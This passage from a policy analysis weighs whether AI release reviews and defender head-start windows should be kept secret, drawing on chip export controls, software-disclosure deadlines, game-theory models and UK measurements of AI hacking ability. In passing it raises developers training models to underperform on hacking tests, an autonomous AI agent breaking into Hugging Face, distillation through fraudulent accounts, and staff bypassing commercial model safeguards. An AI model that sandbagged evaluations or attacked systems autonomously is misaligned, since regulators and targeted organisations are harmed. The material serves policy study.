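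These figures come from analysts and anonymous sources, not customs records, and they combine purchases made for different reasons. Companies that started buying in early 2024 were responding to earlier rules and rumours about the next one, many months before it was published, so keeping its text secret would have done little to stop them. The rush in the final month is a better measure of how much advance notice harmed the United States, although some of those chips may already have been on order.

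By November 2026 BIS was giving almost no notice. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in other countries' data centres, and BIS (2026) announced a rule against this on 15 November that took effect four days later. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide customers headquartered in China with more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that already provided that much have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Goods already in transit have until 21 December 2026.

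The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is dated the day the rule took effect. It advises companies with several data centres to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. BIS had foreseen some of this, and counts data centres together if they are linked and share work. Planning around a threshold is not always evasion, since a company that cuts the number of chips it rents to Chinese customers from 7,000 to 700 has done what BIS wanted.

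BIS also sometimes publishes the date on which a suspended control will return. It has suspended a rule that would extend its restrictions to affiliates of companies on its blacklists. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. An affiliate that wants restricted goods can plan its purchases around that date.

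### Smuggling

Smugglers' customers want the best chips they can get, whether the rule blocking the sale is public or secret, so smugglers don't need a published threshold or a notice period. CSIS cites investigative reports of smuggled orders worth more than $100 million, some for whole servers.

SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to a summary of its research, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At one to two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be roughly a million chips. If most of them arrived illegally, smuggling has supplied China with at least as many chips as sales of the A800 and H800 did. The real number is hard to establish, and the U.S. government's handling of smuggling is in dispute. In November, House Democrats asked for records of an investigation into chip diversion through Singapore, according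 to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

### Could the chip threshold have stayed secret?

Keeping the threshold secret from the public would not have prevented the redesigned chips, because Nvidia had to know what it could sell. In its August 2022 letter, the government told Nvidia that the restriction applied to the A100, the H100 and any future chip that roughly matched the A100 on both computing performance and link speed. The A800 went into production in the third quarter, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Nvidia Skirts U.S. Export Controls to China with Alternative Chip* (2022). Production therefore began before the public rule existed if that was the calendar quarter, or at most about three weeks after the rule came out if it was Nvidia's financial quarter, which ended on 30 October. In either case, Nvidia probably designed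 the chip from what the government had told it privately.

Other people would soon have worked out the threshold. Nvidia had to tell its investors about the letter, and anyone who compared the specifications of the A800 and the A100 could see which number had changed. Distributors, server makers, chip factories and customs officers also needed the figures to do their jobs. BIS put them in the Commerce Control List, the public catalogue of restricted goods. In a briefing that month, BIS (2022) said it would propose the same parameters to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. Even with the full text available, some companies complained that only a few experts could understand the rule, and that others would cancel lawful sales to be safe.

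An AI coverage threshold would be easier to keep from the public, because far fewer companies train models that come near it. But a developer that learned the classified figure from officials would be in the same position as Nvidia was in September 2022.

### Deadlines for revealing software flaws

A researcher who finds a flaw in a company's software usually tells the company first and the public later. Since 2014, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given vendors a fixed deadline of 90 days to release a patch. If a vendor misses it, Project Zero publishes the details. Under its *90+30 policy*, which it followed from 2021, if a vendor met the deadline, Project Zero waited 30 days after the patch so that users could install it. If the patch came out on day 47, for example, Project Zero published on day 77.

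Attackers can also read this policy, so they know that if a vendor delays long enough, an unfixed flaw will become public. Project Zero accepts this risk because the threat of publication gives vendors a reason to fix flaws quickly. De Mooy's proposal that a model should go on sale by default when the time for its review runs out carries a similar risk.

There is fairly good evidence that publishing a flaw makes vendors patch it sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) compared how long vendors took to patch flaws before and after the details became public. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. The study measured the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline works through the threat of publication,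 so a deadline's effect could be larger or smaller. Project Zero's own records show that vendors' average time to fix the flaws it reported fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021, but without a comparison group it is unclear how much of that drop the deadline caused.

#### Whether attacks rise after disclosure

In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, from the same research group, studied attacks recorded by honeypots, or decoy computers. When a vendor released a patch for a previously secret flaw, attacks on it jumped and then declined. When the flaw was already public, the patch reduced attacks at first. So the jump came when attackers first learned about the flaw, and in many cases they learned about it from the patch.

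In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș found a much larger rise using records from 11 million computers running antivirus software. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before they were disclosed. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times, as criminals copied what a few intruders had been doing quietly. But those intruders had been exploiting the flaws for about ten months on average before disclosure, and defenders could do little about a flaw they hadn't heard of. The sample includes only flaws that someone was already exploiting, so the rise would be smaller for a typical flaw.

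In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared security flaws that researchers revealed to everyone immediately with flaws revealed in a controlled way. They report that immediate public disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the potential targets, while the total number of attacks stayed about the same.

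All this evidence is about publishing the details of software flaws. It doesn't show that attackers gained anything from knowing that Project Zero's deadline was 90 days. A release regime that published its review timeline but kept its hacking tasks secret would give attackers much less than the disclosures in these studies did.

In July 2025, Project Zero tried a finer division between what it publishes and what it withholds. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the vendor, the product, the report date and the disclosure deadline, but still withhold the technical details. According to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*, Willis argued that this would not help attackers and would let companies that build on the affected software press for a fix. However, attackers can learn from the notice which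 product is worth searching. That was probably of little use when a search took a skilled person months, but it is more useful to someone with a model that can do the search in hours.

### Patch days

Many vendors release patches on fixed dates. Microsoft has used the second Tuesday of each month since 2003, so that companies can have staff ready to test and install the updates. Attackers can wait to exploit a new flaw until just after patch day, which gives them about a month before the next regular batch. They can also wait for the patches and compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the vendor has fixed.

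The evidence for the first tactic is mostly anecdotal. In the mid-2000s, security companies noticed that some attacks on Microsoft Office appeared just after patch day, but a few cases could be coincidence. Patch days also deliberately create busy periods for defenders, which may attract attackers. Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure had a stronger effect when researchers were reporting many flaws at once, and they suggest that attackers may concentrate on periods when defenders have too much to fix.

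The second tactic is well established. In 2008, David Brumley and colleagues showed that a program could produce a working attack from some Microsoft patches within minutes. Attackers would gain from this whatever day the patch came out. Knowing the date in advance lets attackers have people ready, but it also helps defenders prepare, and they have more work to organise.

#### How quickly attacks now follow a patch

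Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. The average was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates −7 days for 2025, meaning that the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

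The average covers only the small minority of flaws that someone exploited, and a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can lower it a lot. It means that many important attacks begin without help from a vendor's announcement, but not that attackers get to most flaws first. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before Microsoft's patches of late July, and three more did so afterwards.

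AI has also shortened the time attackers need to turn a patch into an attack. Silvanovich (2026), writing for Project Zero in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls zero a reasonable, if imperfect, estimate of that time. That made the 30 days Project Zero used to allow for installing patches pointless, and even harmful, because users thought the flaw was still a secret.

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero dropped those 30 days. It now publishes every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has a patch. The period will shrink to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero kept a few exceptions, including for flaws already under attack, but abolished the grace period for vendors that were slightly late. It had introduced the grace period in 2015, after publishing a Windows flaw two days before the patch day on which Microsoft planned to fix it.

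Vendors had warned that cutting the deadline immediately would put unfixed flaws in attackers' hands, and that companies with no hope of meeting it might stop trying. Project Zero instead gave them a schedule to prepare for, even though attackers can read it too. It also chose a rigid rule because it now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and no longer has time to argue with vendors about whether each one counts as fixed. Officials who review AI models case by case could face the same problem if developers start submitting many more models.

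Other companies have also moved faster while keeping to a timetable. According to Krebs on Security (2026), Mozilla began weekly security updates for Firefox after a release that fixed 271 flaws, which testers had reportedly found with early access to Anthropic's Mythos, and Oracle announced monthly updates for critical flaws. Oracle also kept its quarterly updates. Microsoft kept its monthly Tuesday updates and fixed a record of nearly 200 flaws on 9 June. Code for exploiting at least three of them was already public, according to *Time to Patch* (Krebs on Security, 2026). These companies have more experience of being attacked than any AI regulator, and none of them responded to faster attackers by making its update dates unpredictable.

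### Evidence from AI rules

There is very little direct evidence that anyone has exploited published AI release rules. Most of the literature describes what developers could do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), for example, warns that several techniques make a model more capable with less training compute, which could keep it under the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. But developers use such techniques mainly because compute is expensive, so a model falling under a threshold is weak evidence that its developer was trying to avoid the rules.

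Economists look for this sort of avoidance in tax records. If a tax applies above a certain income and people are adjusting to it, unusually many report incomes just below that level. The same test would be hard to run on AI models because there have been too few. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models were above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations and two were above 10<sup>26</sup>. Outsiders' estimates of training compute can also be wrong by a factor of two or more, which would hide any cluster just below the threshold.

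The same paper forecasts 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold by the end of 2028, so the test may become possible. It would still depend on developers reporting their compute honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check how much compute a developer used or whether it reported every training run.

The counts do show that the EU threshold didn't keep many developers below it. The threshold had been law since August 2024, although its duties began only a year later. The American thresholds provide even less evidence. Biden's order applied at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which few if any public models had reached when Trump repealed the order in January 2025. That month, Biden's Commerce Department issued a rule that would have restricted the export of model weights above a compute threshold, with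 an exemption for open-weight models, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally removed the weights control in November 2026.

#### Releases hurried before a deadline

The EU also gave developers a reason to release early. A general-purpose model that was on the European market before 2 August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act, while a later model has to comply from the start. Yet OpenAI launched GPT-5, its most important model of the year, on 7 August, five days after the cutoff. Either the model wasn't ready or OpenAI didn't think two extra years to comply were worth rushing for.

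Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released new flagship models in the seven weeks before California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The timing may reflect competition rather than an effort to get ahead of the law, since the three were racing one another that autumn and were already publishing the kind of safety report it would soon require. Separating the two motives would take internal documents.

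#### Copying before access closes

An AI developer can copy some of a competitor's work by asking its model millions of questions and training on the answers. A developer that knows when its access will end could collect more answers beforehand. In June 2024, OpenAI gave customers in China about two weeks' notice that it would block their access starting on 9 July. Chinese AI companies used the time to offer those customers free or discounted service. Some customers may also have collected answers for training before the cutoff, but outsiders would have had trouble seeing this.

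More is known about what copiers do when a model comes out. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during the campaign, one of the three, MiniMax, switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day. Anthropic competes with these developers, but it has the records of its own traffic. MiniMax didn't need advance notice of the release, though a published date might have saved it a few hours.

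### What carries over from chips to models

Giving chip buyers longer notice does more harm. If Chinese companies could buy 7 million memory chips in one month, they might have bought nearly twice as many in two. They also use up the chips they buy, so a rule that comes too late to stop them from building one stockpile can still stop them from replacing it.

An adversary needs only one copy of a model's weights, because it can duplicate that copy without limit. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a fast home internet connection can download in a little over two hours. If a government announced on Monday that it would restrict an open-weight model from Friday, anyone who wanted the model could download it by Monday night. Shortening the notice to a day would make almost no difference. Only a rule that applies before release avoids this problem.

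A closed model is more like a supply of chips. Customers never get the weights, but the longer they have access, the more answers they can collect for training and the more software flaws they can find. Advance notice of a withdrawal would therefore do harm, and each extra day would add to it. This is a reason to withdraw a dangerous closed model without warning, as the Commerce Department did in June. BIS showed that this is possible under public rules when it published its remote-access rule and gave new sales four days.

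Developers will probably also design models to stay within the thresholds in AI release rules, and this may be harder to spot than it was with chips. Nvidia advertised the A800's specifications, so BIS could see what the company had done and only had to write a better rule, though that still took a year. A developer would not advertise that it had held a model just under a compute threshold or trained it to do badly on a hacking test.

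The record of software disclosure is most relevant to the defender-first window. Defenders who get a new model early will use it to find flaws, and vendors will then release patches. Attackers can learn from each patch where the flaw was, even if they don't know who had the model or for how long.

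## How much a defender's head start depends on secrecy

A defender-first window works only if defenders fix their systems before attackers get a comparable model. The window's end date may not have to be secret. In two theoretical papers from July 2026, the developer commits to a window in advance, and the window can still protect defenders. How well it protects them depends mainly on how quickly they install patches and whether attackers can get a similar model elsewhere.

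### A race to patch or exploit

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a release as a Stackelberg game in which an AI laboratory moves first. The laboratory commits to a window of weekly rounds during which the defender has the new model and the adversary has only the previous one. It can also release the model to both sides at once or withhold it from both.

The defender and the adversary then compete over one to three software flaws for 48 rounds. In each round, each side gets one attempt at one step on one flaw:

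- The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it.
- The adversary has to find the flaw and write an exploit, the code that uses it to break in. Once a patch is out, the adversary can instead work back from it to an exploit.
- An adversary with a working exploit can attack in every remaining round. Each attack does less damage as users install the patch, and about nine rounds after the patch ships, attacks do none.

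The nine rounds come from an industry estimate that the software sector takes 63 days on average to fix a known flaw.

The chance that an attempt succeeds depends on the AI model. An adversary who has found a flaw has a 14 per cent chance per round of producing an exploit with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and a 26 per cent chance with Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Anthropic announced in April. The defender's chance of producing a patch rises less, from 24 to 31 per cent.

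The researchers solve the game backward, working out each side's best move in the last round, then in the round before it, and so on to the first. They repeat this for every possible window and choose the one that leaves the defender best off after a penalty for each round of delay.

### Why equal access favors the attacker

When both sides had the same model, attacks became more frequent as the model improved, rising from 0.27 per round with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. The defender lost about the same in total, 13.8 units with GPT-4o and 13.2 with Mythos Preview.

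A step with a 25 per cent chance of success each round takes four rounds on average. Adding up the average times for each side's steps gives the average time that side needs to deal with a single flaw.

| Model that both sides use | Adversary's time to a working exploit (weeks) | Defender's time to ship a patch (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
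| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

These sums leave out the shortcut through a published patch and are calculated as if each flaw were the only one. The defender is faster on average with the two oldest models, but the adversary is faster from Opus 4.5 onward, by about three weeks with Mythos Preview. Users then need up to nine more weeks to install the patch, and in this game a better model doesn't speed that up.

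During a defender-first window, the defender has Mythos Preview and needs 10.2 weeks, while the adversary still has Opus 4.6 and needs 11.7 weeks. This puts the defender slightly ahead again. With the adversary held at Opus 4.6, attacks fall to 0.26 per round.

The laboratory limits the defender's head start because it loses something with each round of delay. With two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 rounds, or 168 days. This lowers the frequency of attacks to about 0.27, the same as when both sides had GPT-4o, and gives the defender most of the benefit of a permanent lead. With one flaw, the best head start is 12 rounds, or 84 days. Withholding the model from both sides works less well than a head start because neither side then has a lead.

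### An adversary who knows when the window ends

The adversary in this game knows the length of the window from the first round. It can also see the defender's progress on each patch, which is far more than it could learn from a published release rule. Even so, it attacks less often than it would if everyone got the model at the same time.

Knowing a model's release date doesn't let an adversary use the model any sooner. The adversary can rearrange its work, for example by leaving one flaw until the better model arrives, but the defender can use that time to ship a patch. The adversary also loses nothing by trying to exploit the flaw with the old model in the meantime, so it would act much the same without knowing the date.

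The paper shows that the defender's head start survives an announcement, but announcing the window could still leave the defender worse off than keeping it secret. The race is zero-sum, so hiding information from the opponent can't hurt the defender on average. The paper doesn't solve the game for a hidden window, so it can't show how much secrecy would add.

The game also leaves out the adversary with the most to gain from knowing a date. In the game, neither side has found any flaws at the start, whereas a rival state may already have a stock of them to use before defenders get the new model. But to do that, it needs to know when the defenders' head start begins more than when it ends.

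### How far to trust the 168 days

The researchers estimated the game's success rates by having GPT-5.1 play five personas, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. Each persona based its estimates on benchmark results and the developers' own reports. To test how much the personas' disagreements mattered, the researchers solved the game again with 150 random sets of rates for each new model. A defender-first window was the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of cases, with the highest figure for Mythos Preview. This suggests the disagreements matter little, but the personas may share mistakes because they all ran on the same model.

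The length of the window is less certain than the case for having one. The researchers had no public data on what delay costs a laboratory, so they tried a range of values and picked one that made the choice of window nontrivial. A higher cost shortens the window. They also describe the conversion from rounds to days as approximate, so this paper isn't enough reason for a government to write 168 days into a rule.

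Another weakness is the assumption of full observability, which lets the defender see which flaws the adversary is close to exploiting and patch those first. No real defender can do this. The researchers accept that the assumption exaggerates the defender's strength, but argue that the window would still help because the protection comes from having the better model.

The game probably also makes it too hard to learn from patches. In the game, an adversary with Mythos Preview needs more than three weeks on average to turn a published patch into an exploit, whereas Project Zero now puts that time at close to zero. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model could turn published Firefox fixes into exploits before users had received the update. The defender's real lead is therefore probably shorter than in the game.

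The most serious omission for a debate about secrecy is the possibility of leaks. The adversary is assumed to be unable to steal the new model, copy it or get an equivalent from another developer, so the defender's head start always lasts as long as the laboratory intended.

### Restriction delays only those without a substitute

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, adds most of those routes back into the analysis. An adversary who can't get a new model may build one, steal the weights, train a copy on the original's answers, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign release. Withholding a model therefore delays only people who can't use any of these routes.

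Commey separates sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and well-funded criminal groups, from opportunistic ones, who mostly use what is easily available. Restricting access to a model delays the opportunistic ones more. It also delays many defenders, such as small hospitals, which couldn't and wouldn't steal a model's weights.

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries get a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. These rates are constant, so the average wait is the inverse of the rate, about 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 for defenders. After one year of restriction, an adversary has a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute and a defender 50 per cent. Releasing the model at the start would have raised both to 100 per cent, a larger gain for the defender.

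Commey calls this access inversion. If λ is a group's rate and ρ is the discount rate, which makes later access count for less, the group's expected discounted time with the capability is:

λ ÷ [ρ(λ + ρ)]

With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, this comes to 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders. A restriction always gives more access to the group that finds substitutes faster, whether that is sophisticated adversaries or defenders.

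That doesn't make immediate release the better policy, because it would also help every opportunistic attacker, and nobody could recall the weights. In Commey's baseline, a defender-first window scores slightly better than releasing the weights at once with safeguards, and both score much better than restricting access permanently. Across 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards came first in 44 per cent and the window in 31 per cent. These shares aren't probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges for the assumptions, and the shares changed a lot when the ranges did. The rates of 0.95 and 0.70 are also illustrative, and Commey notes that nobody has measured the real ones.

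### The chance that defenders finish first

In Commey's model, a defender-first window gives an exclusive head start only if the defender deploys its protection before two other events: a sophisticated adversary getting a substitute, and the public release. The chance of this is:

P = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>)

Here μ is the defender's deployment rate, λ is the adversary's rate of finding substitutes, and τ is the length of the window in years. The first part of the formula is the chance that the defender would finish before the adversary if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

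Suppose the defender's average deployment time is the 63 days from Landolt and colleagues' game. Then μ is 365 ÷ 63, or about 5.8 a year. With Commey's 0.95 for the adversary, the first part is 0.86. For a 30-day window, the second part is 0.43, so the defender has about a 37 per cent chance of finishing first. For a 168-day window, the second part is 0.96 and the chance is about 82 per cent.

If announcing the window made adversaries try harder and doubled their rate to 1.90, the chances would fall to about 35 and 73 per cent. The table also covers the cases where no adversary ever finds a substitute and where defenders take 146 days on average to deploy, as in Commey's baseline.

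| Average deployment time | Window | No adversary finds a substitute | Adversary's rate is 0.95 | Announcement doubles the rate to 1.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 30 days | 38% | 37% | 35% |
| 63 days | 168 days | 93% | 82% | 73% |
| 146 days | 30 days | 19% | 18% | 17% |
| 146 days | 168 days | 68% | 58% | 49% |

With a 30-day window, perfect secrecy would barely improve a defender's chance of finishing in time. A defender who needs 63 days on average to deploy has a 37 per cent chance, which would rise to 38 per cent if secrecy kept every adversary from finding a substitute. Halving the deployment time would raise it to about 59 per cent, even without perfect secrecy. One way to deploy faster is to have staff and test systems ready when the model arrives, which is easier for defenders who know the schedule.

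Secrecy could matter more over 168 days, since doubling the adversary's rate lowers the defender's chance by 9 percentage points. The rate would have to rise about sixfold before that chance dropped to one in two. It isn't clear which rows of the table are closer to American practice, because the American government's own review lasts 30 days and the executive order sets no length for the defenders' window that follows.

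The doubling is only an assumption, and an announcement could have the opposite effect. Commey assumes that an adversary puts more effort into finding a substitute when access is worth more to it. A spy agency that knew a model would go on sale in a month might decide that stealing it wasn't worth the risk. A six-month wait would make theft more attractive. Hiding a window's length would therefore help most when the window is long, but a long window is also harder to hide. By August, roughly 100 organisations had early access to covered models, according to De Mooy, and each of them would notice how long the public had been waiting.

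The formula also leaves out leaks from the selected defenders. If there were many of them and one was careless, the adversary's real rate could be much higher than 0.95. The best protection is to choose defenders with good security and keep their names private, which even most critics of the secret framework would accept.

### Project Glasswing and the Firefox fixes

The best-documented case so far of defenders getting a head start is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* describes the recipients as a handful of organisations. One was Mozilla, which makes Firefox.

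Mozilla used Opus 4.6 to find 22 security flaws, which it fixed in Firefox 148. It then used an early version of Mythos Preview to find 271 more, which it fixed in Firefox 150, released in April 2026, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Its engineers had expected attackers always to have some advantage, because an attacker needs only one flaw and nobody had the resources to look for all of them. They now argue that flaws are finite and defenders can find them all.

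Mozilla gave more detail the next month in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). It rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as opening a web page could trigger them. Few would have been enough alone to take over a computer, because Firefox has several layers of protection and an attacker usually has to combine flaws to get through. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in all, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

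This happened without much secrecy about the arrangement. Anthropic announced the programme, and Mozilla publicly named the model it had used as soon as the fixes were out. But Mozilla normally withholds detailed bug reports for several months after a fix, to protect users who are slow to update, and this time it published only a small sample early.

Mozilla's results also depended heavily on preparation. Before it got Mythos Preview, Mozilla had built a system that used publicly available models to search the code, test each suspected flaw, remove duplicates and pass the rest to engineers, and it could swap in the new model when it arrived. The jump from 22 flaws to 271 therefore reflects both a better model and a better system. A software company that doesn't know whether or when it will get early access has less reason to build such a system, although Mozilla found it useful even with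 public models.

Most early users probably can't match Mozilla's results. Mozilla controls its own code, employs specialists and can send updates straight to its users, while a factory may run software whose maker no longer exists. Schneier (2026) therefore thinks the technology favors defenders if they can patch and ship quickly (*Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*). There is also no count of the attacks that the Firefox fixes prevented. Some of the flaws had been in the code for 15 or 20 years, and attackers might not have found them for another ten.

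By October, defenders had too few people to handle everything researchers had found. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical disclosures that month and cites a Wall Street Journal report that incident responders were under strain. Lambert's best guess was that this showed the system working, as more people joined the effort to patch the internet. The strain also suggests that deploying patches had become the slowest step for many organisations, and a longer head start would help them with that more than a secret one.

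### How far open-weight models trail

A defender's head start ends when the same model is released publicly, but it also effectively ends when someone publishes the weights of another model that is just as good at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, has been measuring how long that takes.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated company networks, where a model carries out a long attack by itself, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considered the second comparison weaker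 evidence because it had only a few such networks.

A new Chinese model, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, seemed at first to be further behind. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI published a joint assessment in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

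Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October, and Moonshot published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that the model matched Anthropic's closed model from June on three new simulated networks. AISI concluded that the gap of four to seven months had "broadly held". Epoch AI, an American institute that tracks AI progress, had reached a similar figure in October with a different index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that index, six to seven months behind.

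The finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5 is based on small numbers. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that, on one network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three attempts out of ten and Mythos 5 in two. The networks had no human defenders, so the tests don't show that either model could break into a well-protected company. But Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

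The lag is short enough to affect how long a window is useful. If an equivalent open-weight model appeared four months into a 168-day window (about five and a half months), the last seven weeks would keep the capability from very few serious attackers. Some would still lack the equipment to run it, since Moonshot recommended at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, but a state has those and a criminal group could rent them.

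In the worked example, an adversary who just waited for an open-weight equivalent, and got one after five and a half months on average, would have a rate of about 2.2 a year, more than double Commey's 0.95. The defender's chance of finishing first would be about 35 per cent with a 30-day window and 71 per cent with 168 days. So ordinary progress in open-weight models could hurt defenders at least as much as an announcement that made every adversary try twice as hard.

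This calculation is a little too pessimistic, because it allows for some adversaries getting a substitute in the first week. If no adversary had a substitute for the first 120 days and every adversary had one after that, the chances would be about 38 and 85 per cent. Defenders would then have roughly four safe months, and the main question would be whether they used them.

### What the exclusion of open models does to the case for secrecy

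The American framework covers only closed models, according to the people who described it to Axios. Its officials can influence when Anthropic or OpenAI releases a model, but an adversary can get much the same hacking ability from an open-weight model some months later without knowing anything about the framework. If the secrecy protects a head start, it does so for four to seven months at most, unless open-weight models fall further behind closed ones.

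Attackers can also plan around the lag, because AISI publishes it. In its December post, AISI wrote that the lag "gives advance notice" of when frontier abilities will be available without a closed developer's protections. AISI had defenders in mind, but criminals can read the post too. AISI evidently judged that the warning was worth more to defenders, because they need the time to install patches, while attackers only have to wait.

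Adding open models to the framework would not close the gap by itself, because the United States can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing weights. For example, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before Moonshot released the weights, but the institutes could only assess the model, not delay its release. (The assessment also shows that the reported pause on CAISI's publications in June was not total.) If "state-of-the-art" in the framework means close to the best model available, Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably have fallen outside it anyway, because by November American developers had much stronger models.

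For American open-weight models, the exclusion is a choice, because the government could act before release. There is a reasonable argument for it. Commey shows that when a hostile state already has an equivalent model, holding back another one leaves the state's abilities unchanged and takes a tool away from defenders. Holding it back is then worthwhile only if it prevents enough misuse by less capable attackers, or enough lasting harm, to outweigh the defenders' loss.

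Defenders sometimes need open models. In July, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked real attack code. The staff completed the analysis, which covered more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, by running the open model GLM-5.2 on their own servers. As Commey points out, this was one incident with no controlled comparison, so it can't show how often commercial safeguards hinder defenders.

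If officials exclude open models because adversaries will soon have an equivalent whatever the government does, they can't also claim that keeping the review procedure secret will deny adversaries the capability for long. They could still claim that secrecy protects defenders' head start until then, and a head start of months is valuable. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break into the hardest of AISI's simulated networks, but two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have.

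Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones in 2027. For a water company with old control systems, that is the date that matters, and it is already public. The company can't learn from the American framework whether it can use one of the stronger models before then, or how to apply for access.

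## What predictability is worth to developers and their customers

A developer has to rent servers, set prices and sign contracts before a model goes on sale, and its customers then build products around the model. Both lose money when the release date moves unexpectedly. Suppose a review takes 30 days on average and idle servers cost a developer $2 million a day. If every review takes exactly 30 days, the developer can book servers from day 30 and none sit idle. If half the reviews take 10 days and half take 50, the same booking leaves the servers idle for 20 days half the time. Each of those delays costs $40 million, or $20 million when averaged over all reviews. The rest of the time, the model is cleared 20 days before the servers are available. The average review takes 30 days in both cases, so the entire loss comes from not knowing how long each review will take.

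How much a company can foresee depends on its place in the market as well as on the rules.

| Group | Unpublished framework | Published rules, secret tests | Case-by-case decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers that officials briefed | The procedure, but not how officials will read its main terms | The procedure, the default and the appeal, plus a fair guess at the test result | Whatever officials choose to tell them |
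| Smaller developers that missed the briefing | The executive order and some leaks | The same procedure, with a rougher guess at the test result | Very little, since they have few contacts in Washington |
| Open-weight developers | That they are probably exempt | Whether they are exempt, and whether they may volunteer | Whether officials have acted against similar models before |
| Companies that build on a model | Almost nothing | The longest normal delay, and what can lead to a withdrawal | Nothing until it happens |

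The United States decided case by case in June and July and has had an unpublished framework since August. No government has yet combined published rules with a secret test of hacking ability, so the middle column describes what De Mooy and others have proposed.

### Large developers

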